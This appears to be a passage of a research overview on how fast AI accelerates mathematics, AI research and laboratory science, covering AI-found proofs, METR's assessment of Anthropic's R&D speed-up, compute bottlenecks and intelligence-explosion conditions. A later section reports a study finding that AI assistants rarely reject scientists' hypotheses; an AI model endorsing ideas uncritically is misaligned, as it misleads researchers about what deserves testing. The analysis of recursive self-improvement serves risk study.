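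Steps that depend on each other logically don't always have to be worked on in order. In mathematics, researchers can assume a missing step and work on the later ones, and if the step is eventually proved, everything they derived from it is proved too. Engineers can sometimes do this, as with the Manhattan Project's gas plant, but they risk a great deal of money, and they can't do it when the next step requires measuring something that doesn't exist yet. The critical path is therefore probably longer in technology than in mathematics, relative to the total work.

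The local smoothing conjecture was also proved out of the expected order. It implies Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which asks how little room one needs to turn a needle through every direction. Mathematicians had tended to work upward from Kakeya, the weakest of the three, and had settled it in three dimensions only in 2025. OpenAI then published a proof of local smoothing, the strongest, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), which settled the other two in every dimension. Its models had found the proof on October 18 and formalized it in Lean the next day. A proof of a strong statement can establish weaker ones along the way, so this proof may contain some of the intermediate steps. But nobody had to publish, teach and absorb those steps first.

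Judging by the dates, the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies, looks more like a chain. Since 1965 the standard method has taken about n log n steps for n measurements, and most experts doubted that anyone could do much better. On October 6 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer steps, both for the Fourier transform and for multiplying whole numbers, as Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). David Harvey, an expert on multiplication, noted the same month that people had widely believed n log n to be the best possible for multiplication.

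On November 24 OpenAI proved how many operations the Fourier transform requires in the standard linear-circuit model, which allows a computer only to add numbers and multiply them by constants. Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026) that the best possible method takes about n times the square root of log n operations for n measurements. For a million measurements, that is about 4.5 million operations instead of the fast Fourier transform's 20 million, ignoring constant factors that could matter a lot in practice.

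The November result came seven weeks after the October algorithm, but it isn't clear whether it depended on it. A full answer needs both a method that achieves the bound and a proof that no method can beat it. The October algorithm might have been the starting point for the better method. Or it might have helped only by showing that n log n was worth trying to improve on, in which case a researcher who had been told so could have skipped it. A faster algorithm is not much use for the proof. One could test the dependence by giving the same model the November problem without the October algorithm and seeing how much longer it took. If the November result did need the October algorithm, two steps of a chain took at most seven weeks; otherwise, it came from the backlog of problems that could already have been solved before October.

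The Riemann case is therefore the only one of these with good evidence for a chain. It shows that a sequence of hard, dependent steps can go very fast when hardly any of them involve waiting. But people noticed it because it succeeded, so it doesn't show how many chains AI systems have started and abandoned.

People may also have been close behind. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had a draft proof of about 900 pages, written without AI. Masullo had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier, but he says it has problems and is far from ready, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. If the proof works, the Riemann hypothesis will be one of many discoveries made twice at nearly the same time, and Claude's head start will look much shorter than 167 years.

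### What has not fallen

Progress on other problems has been smaller or has taken a different form. An elliptic curve is a type of equation, such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions it has. The record rank was at least 28 from 2006 until 2024, when it rose to at least 29. AI-assisted searches then raised it by three more, to at least 32, between August and November 2026.

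But the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 (*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, Quanta Magazine, November 2026). Nobody knows whether ranks can keep rising forever. Records like these are also less sequential than they look, because a searcher doesn't need a curve of rank 30 to find one of rank 32. AI extended the existing method and sped it up, which is useful, and is what one would expect from more and faster workers without better ideas.

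P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Almost all experts think the answer is no. The question was still open on December 3, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (December 2026). VP versus VNP is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, and people disagree about whether it is the next-to-last step or only a side branch. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post on November 25 that he now felt in his bones that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, also believes that P and NP are different, but sees no good approach to a proof. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), he stands by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

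Both know the field very well, so their disagreement mostly shows how hard it is to tell in advance how many steps a result will take. Forecasts in this field have been poor. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. That is a reason to be cautious about Fortnow's prediction, but one problem being solved early is not a reason to think the next one will be.

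In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky concluded from the Riemann proof that the methods behind it should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He thought people could reasonably have suspected before then that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Williams, by contrast, raises the possibility that these abilities do not extend much beyond mathematics and programming.

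Yudkowsky's phrase leaves out how long the test takes. A clinical trial is a definite test, and so is building a reactor and switching it on. The tests for Go, ciphers and Lean proofs are quick and cheap as well as definite, so a learner can be wrong millions of times in a few days. It is reasonable to expect similar progress wherever a computer can check the result, but much less safe to expect it where researchers have to wait to see how a patient responds.

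### Whether the problems are running out

Lists of famous unsolved problems in mathematics are getting shorter. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and people solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, before AI systems contributed to any. By late November 2026, the Navier–Stokes and Riemann problems had also been solved. According to a Yam News report that month, the remaining problems were P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and half of the Yang–Mills problem.

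Something similar is happening to the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a benchmark of 68 significant ones that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom chose them, and AI systems have to prove or disprove each within a fixed budget. The benchmark is a better test of discovery than Tier 4 because nobody knew the answers when Bloom chose the problems. The fixed budget should also show whether later models solve fewer of the remaining problems per dollar, which would suggest that the easy ones had already been solved.

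A fixed list of open problems can't be used to judge whether mathematics as a whole is running out of them. Erdős died in 1996, so the number of his problems still open can only fall, however many new questions the solutions raise.

Some opportunities end. The November result on the Fourier transform includes a proof that no linear circuit can beat the new bound by more than a constant factor. In Jones's model, by contrast, nobody can tell whether the best recipe is still to come. Even a mind that thinks a million times faster could not beat the bound by more than that without changing the rules, for instance by allowing other kinds of operation, and that would be a new problem.

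Other results have already led to more work. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's from September. The Riemann proof leaves mathematicians the more general hypothesis to settle and a very long argument to simplify. It may also contain methods they can use elsewhere, but Williams writes that it is too long and rough to tell yet. Tao said in March that mathematicians value such problems partly because solving them should take a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between old kinds. The proof will open more questions than it closes if it contains either, but if it turns out to be an enormous combination of known techniques, it will have used up a great opportunity and created fewer new ones.

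## Measured speed-ups in AI research

AI research involves more waiting than mathematics and less than the laboratory sciences. AI researchers think and write code, but they also wait for computers to train and test models, and their chips limit how many experiments they can run. Yudkowsky guessed in 2017 that if AI researchers were sped up a thousand times, their field might progress only fifty times faster.

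One guess is that researchers working a thousand times faster would speed up progress only fiftyfold. A year of progress would then take about a week, and 95% of the extra speed would be wasted. Nobody could check this guess in 2017, and no researcher works a thousand times faster today. But AI systems now help staff at the leading AI companies enough that we can start to measure how much of that help leads to better AI.

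### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on its models, training compute and staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks, which have clear right answers, about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

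The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

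METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up its competitors. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

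The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival interpretation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores showed a similar change more than a year later. Perhaps both companies got the same one-time boost from the same training method, reinforcement learning (RL) on reasoning, but at different times. That would fit the lower figure of 1.4 for the whole industry. The public data can't rule this out, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

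METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers also use computing power to test ideas. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has good reason to buy more computing power. Once Tadepalli allows for this extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration drops below 50%. A supporter of METR's estimate could answer that AI caused the extra purchases too, but that wouldn't show what faster thinking achieves when computing power is scarce.

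Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace of progress the company sustained before AI contributed much, provided AI is plausibly the cause of the speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on anything it had observed.

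### Why 45 times the code can mean twice the progress

Anthropic's figures for code are much larger. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to a securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision in August, up from under 1% in February.

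Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what an earlier figure implied. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, a figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI helps with nothing else. If C is the amount of code and N is the amount of everything else, research output in the simplest version is

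output = C^0.5 × N^0.5

Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output per researcher.

Output rises by a factor of 2.7 to 3 whether or not extra code can easily make up for a shortage of other work. If it can't, researchers must have moved most of their time away from coding, so to produce 8 times the code they must have been coding at least 23 times as fast. If it can, they would have spent most of their time coding, and a speedup of about five would be enough. The eightfold increase in code also rules out the extreme case in which every line requires a fixed amount of other work, because researchers could then at most have doubled their code, however fast they wrote it.

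More output per researcher doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety:

software progress = (research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

With computing power held fixed, 2.8 times the labor gives about 1.8 times the progress.

The same reasoning applies to the newer figure, with two adjustments. First, AI tends to write longer code for the same job. In a 2025 METR experiment, programmers added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the margin of error was wide. Second, software is only one source of progress, since companies also train models with more computing power each year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that software must advance 2.5 to 3 times as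 fast to double the pace of overall progress, which implies that software normally supplies between half and two thirds of overall progress.

| Quantity | Compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code per engineer | 45 times |
| Code, allowing for greater length | about 25 times |
| Output per researcher | about 5 times |
| Software progress, with the same computing power | about 2.4 times |
| Overall progress in capabilities | about 1.7 to 1.9 times |

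So the two measurements are compatible. The table doesn't confirm METR's estimate, because the exponents are guesses and the result is sensitive to them. Kwa's result is also much less stable for larger increases in code. At 25 times the code, output per researcher could be anywhere from 3.5 to 7 times as high, depending on how well code substitutes for other work. The 45-fold and 8-fold figures use different baselines and may count different groups of people, so we shouldn't read them as a fivefold jump in one quarter.

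Much of the extra code may also be worth little. Kwa mentions a tool that nobody at METR would have bothered to write by hand, which draws all the dependencies between the tasks in a project. The share of code that Claude writes is even harder to interpret. An engineer who now writes nothing by hand could be ten times as productive, or hardly more productive at all. The 26% figure depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it describes who leads the work, not how quickly they finish it.

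### How much faster the researchers are

Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, works backward from the pace of software progress to estimate how much labor has sped up. If software progress is two to three times as fast, and experiments matter about as much as labor, then labor must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster researchers also reach the harder ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more help. Cotra therefore guesses that the labor speedup is now about tenfold.

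Cotra means that it is as if everyone at Anthropic lived through ten days for each day outside, not that each researcher has become a team of ten. The company probably couldn't have matched this by hiring any number of people. This is Yudkowsky's distinction between faster minds and more minds. We can also now compare the guess from 2017 with a first measurement, in which about ten times the speed produced two to three times the software progress.

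The tenfold figure is an inference, however, and there is little direct evidence for it. Anthropic's staff report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, but such reports have been wrong before. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. In the spring of 2026, when the reported gain at Anthropic was fourfold, Greenblatt guessed in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the real gain was about 1.55-fold.

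A randomized experiment avoids that problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This compares one model with another, so the speedup over working without AI is presumably larger. But METR counted only the hours people spent actively working, so the result provides little evidence about time spent waiting.

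### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI found

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speedup in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to extra computing power and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026).

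Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression a month later. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The situation may have changed since October, or he may have meant that AI now does much of the work without making it much faster. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements. It is also a useful check on Anthropic's figures, since it shows that AI can write most of a company's code without visibly changing the company's pace.

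OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports the pretraining loss of thirteen models on OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the stage in which developers train a model to predict large amounts of text, before it learns to reason or follow instructions. The loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

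This doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Loss leaves out everything a model learns in later training, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). By this measure GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are almost equal, although they came out nearly three years apart. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training. Loss also fell so slowly before 2026 that almost any improvement would be a large multiple of the earlier rate. If it had fallen twice as fast in that period, the same drop since then would count as a 3.5-fold speedup.

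The recent drop may also reflect a backlog of research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If ordinary human research piled up and then produced results together, the steep line shows a company catching up, and it should flatten when the backlog is gone. A backlog can explain several months of rapid progress but is unlikely to explain several years. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact of OpenAI's measurement method, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Results from a few more models would help to settle this.

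### Whether thinking can replace computing power

None of these measurements directly shows what happens at much higher speeds. Suppose researchers work nine times as fast and software progress triples, which is within Cotra's range. This could be because progress rises with the square root of labor, as in Cotra's calculation, or because a quarter of the original time was spent waiting. Both explanations fit the measurement exactly, but they imply very different rates of progress for even faster researchers.

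| Speed of researchers | Progress, square-root rule | Progress, a quarter of the time is waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 3 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.9 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 4 times |

Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 would give 45 times at the bottom of the middle column, so Yudkowsky's guess of fifty is close to what these economic models imply. But if the right column is correct, Yudkowsky's guess was more than ten times too high, and Anthropic has already achieved most of the possible gain.

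The two rules differ in what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can make up for a shortage of another. The square-root rule has a σ of 1, and the waiting rule has a σ of 0.5. If σ is above 1, researchers could make almost unlimited progress with a fixed stock of chips by thinking harder about each experiment. If σ is 0, they need a fixed amount of computing power for every unit of thought, so extra thinking is useless without more computing power.

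Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what AI companies bought. If a company can easily replace researchers with computing power, it should buy much more computing power when the price falls relative to wages. In their equation, K is the computing power a company uses for research, H is its staff, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of computation:

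ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

A study of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 found that computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and that the companies bought much more of it per employee. From this, the study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computation and labour, at 2.58. If that is right, thinking and computing power are good substitutes.

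But the models also got much bigger, so testing an idea on something close to the best current model takes far more computation than before. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version in which research depends on how many near-frontier experiments a company can run. If computation becomes ten times cheaper while the best models need a hundred times as much of it, each such experiment costs ten times more. Companies spent a growing share of their money on these experiments even as they became more expensive, which suggests that companies couldn't do without them. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

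The same purchases therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether research needs computation in general or experiments at the frontier. The choice largely decides whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion while the stock of chips stays the same. In the notation of Jones's equation, with γ for the weight of computing power in research, the conditions are:

| Elasticity | An explosion requires |
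|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ) × λ > β |
| σ below 1 | β < 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

With Greenblatt's exponents, the middle condition holds only if λ/β is above about 1.8. Most of the range that Chan and colleagues cite for AI software, 1.2 to 1.9, is below that. The condition for σ below 1 is so strict that if it held, research by people alone would explode.

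We can't tell from the data which version to believe. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because they had that ratio only for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second version, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

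Drawing on METR's assessment, Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that labor has already roughly doubled the pace of AI research without a shortage of computing power, so values of σ near zero can't be right. A shortage could still appear later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, so researchers with a fixed stock of chips would never find them. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than before, but became only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow, and says it "still could go either way".

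This argument assumes that labor grew faster and computing power did not, which Tadepalli disputes. If Anthropic bought more computing power for experiments at the same time, the doubling is much weaker evidence of what labor can do by itself. Anthropic has proposed that companies publish, among other things, how they allocate computing power. With several years of such figures, economists could estimate σ without guessing at the ratio.

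### Choosing better experiments

Whitfill and Wu also assume that AI systems are no better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. A researcher who can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. A better mind would then spend less time waiting, as Yudkowsky expected, and *TasteVal* measures a version of this effect.

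Its designers separated choosing experiments from carrying them out. The AI system they test, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words and interprets the results. A second AI system, the same in every run, writes the code and runs it on a single chip. Each Researcher has 40 hours of computing time for each of eight problems, such as selecting data for pretraining. The designers hired 24 human experts to do the Researcher's job under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

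To reach the same result, human experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best system, Claude Opus 5.5 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Because each Researcher runs one experiment at a time, the AI also finishes sooner, taking about 17 hours for what takes an expert 40. An AI run cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for a human run.

This ratio has doubled every three months since December 2025, after doubling every fourteen months before that. But the quality of the final results, ignoring how long they took, has doubled about every fifteen months throughout. So AI systems reach the experts' results sooner and sooner, while the amount by which they surpass those results grows at the same rate as before. This is what one would expect if each further improvement were harder to find. The designers also classified 540 of the AI systems' final submissions and found none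 with a component new to the literature, although the human submissions had none either.

A researcher who could predict the result of an experiment wouldn't have to run it. In a separate test on more than a thousand experiments, AI systems closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by October 2030. More thinking may also help. When the designers made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it used computing time about 1.4 times as efficiently, though the margin of error includes no improvement.

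The problems favor AI because a program can score any answer within minutes. When the designers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems this could be chance. Frontier AI researchers rarely have such a clear measure of success, and their experiments are far too large for a single chip. The 2.3 shows that better judgment can replace a lot of waiting on small problems that are easy to score, but it is weaker evidence about experiments that take months.

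### Data

Progress in AI also depends on the data models learn from. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models using different combinations of recipe and collection, and compared how well the models answered questions. The newer collections made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes 3.7 times.

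If that also holds for large models, a faster intelligence that only thought up better algorithms would miss the larger gains from better data. But thinking can improve data too. The newer collections are better partly because people gathered more text and partly because they found better ways to extract and filter it. An AI system could find such methods very quickly, and could also generate its own practice problems, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself.

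That works best where a program can check the answers. Training a model to run a factory or treat a rare disease requires records of what happened when people tried, and those accumulate only as fast as factories operate and patients are treated. Forethought argued in September 2026 that data will slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it. This seems plausible for AI research, where experiments generate a lot of data, but less certain for skills that a model can learn only from the outside world.

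### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, combines such obstacles into a general case against an explosion. He calls this "lossy self-improvement", meaning that AI helps to build better AI, but friction uses up so much of each gain that progress stays close to linear. Many of the figures above fit this description. At Anthropic, 45 times as much code led to perhaps 5 times the output per researcher and twice the progress, and at Google DeepMind a great deal of AI-written code had no visible effect on the pace.

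Losses of this kind still allow a speedup. Even under the square-root rule, researchers who worked a hundred times as fast would make ten times the progress, although 90% of their extra speed would be wasted. Lambert's conclusion that progress will stay linear requires the losses to grow about as fast as the help from AI. A large but constant loss isn't enough, just as a constant fraction of idle researchers only delays an explosion.

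Progress can also look steady even while AI contributes more to it. If AI's help grows only as fast as new ideas get harder to find, a graph of capabilities is a straight line, much as Kurzweil expected for Moore's law. The line would bend upward if the help grew faster than the difficulty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that too.

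Lambert's best evidence is that, according to nostalgebraist, the slopes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores each roughly doubled once, and the curves were roughly straight before and after. If AI's contribution were compounding, the slope should have kept rising after the change, but with only a year of noisy data from Anthropic, it is too early to say whether it has. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. If Lambert is right, the scores should follow another fairly straight line, so it should be easy to tell the two apart by the end of 2027.

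## Fields that have to wait for experiments

An AI researcher can often test an idea by running a computer for a few days. A biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow, and a doctor may have to wait years to find out whether a drug keeps patients alive. The argument about sequences is strongest in such fields. If each step needs an experiment, and researchers need its result to choose the next experiment well, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster will spend nearly all its time waiting.

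### Accelerators, telescopes and laboratories that close at night

In 2013, Yudkowsky accepted this objection for particle physics and parts of astronomy, where he saw no obvious way for faster thinking to speed things up. He wrote that astronomers who thought twice as fast would just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. In particle physics, for example, theorists predicted a particle called the Higgs boson in 1964, but nobody could confirm that it existed without a powerful enough accelerator. European governments approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, engineers first sent particles around it in 2008, and physicists announced the discovery in 2012.

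Yudkowsky took the overnight closing of laboratories as a sign that people limit the speed of progress in most fields. These laboratories have some room to speed up. If people use the equipment eight hours a day, it will be busy around the clock once they work three times as fast. To speed up further, the laboratory needs more or better equipment.

Yudkowsky expected investment to move to faster instruments at that point, but he recognized that instruments take time to build. The collider took fourteen years from approval to first beam. Better engineers might have halved that time, but they would still have had to dig, manufacture thousands of magnets and cool them.

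### A civilization in a box

Yudkowsky proposed picturing a fast mind as a civilization in a locked box with slow internet access, instead of as a lonely spirit trapped in a statue. The people in the box can order materials and request experiments, and while they wait they can prepare for every likely reply.

Yudkowsky's example of a request was a custom protein, which some laboratories in 2013 would make from an emailed DNA sequence in 72 hours. To a civilization that thinks a thousand times faster than we do, 72 hours feels like about eight years. That is enough time to plan the next order for each possible outcome, so planning adds almost nothing to the total. A hundred orders, each depending on the one before, would take 300 days. If each step were a three-month study in mice, a hundred steps would take the same civilization 25 years. Yudkowsky expected the waiting to seem fairly short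 from outside, but that depends on the civilization finding a route with few steps or quick ones.

He suggested such a route, arguing that if predicting the shapes of proteins turned out to be a purely intellectual problem, molecular nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) would probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins in 2020, and six years later there is no such nanotechnology. This isn't a fair test of his whole argument, because he imagined a superintelligence that would also design the machines, while AlphaFold only predicts shapes. But it does show that a long-standing problem can be solved without the remaining steps soon following.

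AlphaFold also shows what thinking can get out of existing data. It can predict a protein's shape in minutes, when a laboratory might take months to determine it. But it learned from roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century, and a civilization in a box would have needed those structures too.

In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. Considering a theory is much easier than knowing that it is true, and three frames would fit countless other theories. Yet the history of general relativity partly supports him. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite match Newton's theory, but nobody thought of the right explanation until Einstein did in 1915.

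### Eleven months for a vaccine

COVID-19 vaccines show how long the rest of development takes when the design takes almost no time. Chinese scientists released the virus's genome on January 11, 2020. Two days later, the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of an mRNA vaccine, which gives the body's cells instructions for making one of the virus's proteins. This vaccine was the first mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 to enter human trials.

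| Period in 2020 | Days | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 to 13 | 2 | Designing the vaccine |
| January 13 to March 16 | 63 | Making and checking the first batch, preparing the first trial |
| March 16 to July 27 | 133 | Small trials to test safety and find the dose |
| July 27 to November 16 | 112 | Large trial, up to its first result |
| November 16 to December 18 | 32 | Further follow-up, application and US authorization |

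A designer who thought a thousand times faster would have saved two days out of 342. People also spent some of the other 340 days thinking, for instance about how to run the trials, but they did most of that work while the project was already waiting for something else.

The researchers overlapped whatever they could. They tested the vaccine on monkeys while human volunteers were receiving it. The second phase of human trials began on May 29, while doctors were still following the volunteers from the first, and the large trial began before the second phase had finished. Moderna expanded its production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Pfizer and BioNTech, whose mRNA vaccine reached the US market a week earlier, tested four candidates at the same time.

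Other steps had to happen in order. Researchers had to choose a dose before the large trial, and only the small trials could show which doses were tolerable and produced enough antibodies. In the large trial, each volunteer had a second injection 28 days after the first, and researchers started counting infections 14 days after that, so no volunteer could add to the main result until six weeks after their first injection.

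The trial also had to wait for people to catch the disease. If N volunteers receive a placebo and a fraction r of them fall ill each month, the expected time until K of them have done so is

time = K / (N × r)

About 15,000 people received the placebo, and roughly 0.47% of them, or about 70 people, fell ill each month. The first result came from 95 infections, 90 of them in the placebo group, which would take a little over five weeks to occur at that rate. Twice as many volunteers would have halved those five weeks but not shortened the six weeks before them. The same trial would have needed about a year to record as many infections if the disease had been ten times rarer.

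The design took only two days partly because earlier advances had turned a hard problem into an easy one. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed in 2005 how to alter mRNA so that it provokes less inflammation. In 2017, researchers working on MERS, a related virus, published a way to hold the protein in the right shape. Much of this earlier work could have gone faster, since Karikó spent years failing to win grants. The trials were quick partly because the disease was spreading everywhere.

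### More ideas than anyone can test

Scientists who use AI are starting to report a similar imbalance between thinking and testing. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The researchers said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

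Saving seven hours is a modest gain, since someone who does 45 hours' work in 38 can get only about 18% more done in the same week. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI.

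But physical work is not yet the main constraint for most scientists. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu, Gamble (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of respondents said their constraint was physical experiments or data collection. In the physical sciences and engineering, it was closer to a third. Many scientists could evidently still go faster with more help thinking, reading and writing.

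A growing backlog doesn't prove that there are more good ideas, either. Codreanu told Gamble that the study hadn't examined the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected that many deserved a test. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the researchers behind 121,640 preprints to judge hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in their own papers. The title suggests one reason for caution, since an assistant that seldom rejects an idea makes the queue longer without helping anyone decide what to test first.

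For *How scientists use Claude* (2026), Anthropic's economists classified about 207,000 research sessions by field and task. According to Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), data gathering takes up 28.6% of research time but only 11.5% of sessions in the general version of Claude, and scientists hardly use Claude for most physical tasks. OpenAI found a similar concentration on desk work among 1,819 academic users of ChatGPT. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji report that reading and writing make up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

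The Anthropic study also modeled how much research output could rise on a fixed budget, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports the main estimates. If everyone used today's AI, output would roughly double in computing and statistics and rise 41% in chemistry. If AI did all non-physical work, output would rise 15- to 16-fold in the most computational fields but only three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical tasks.

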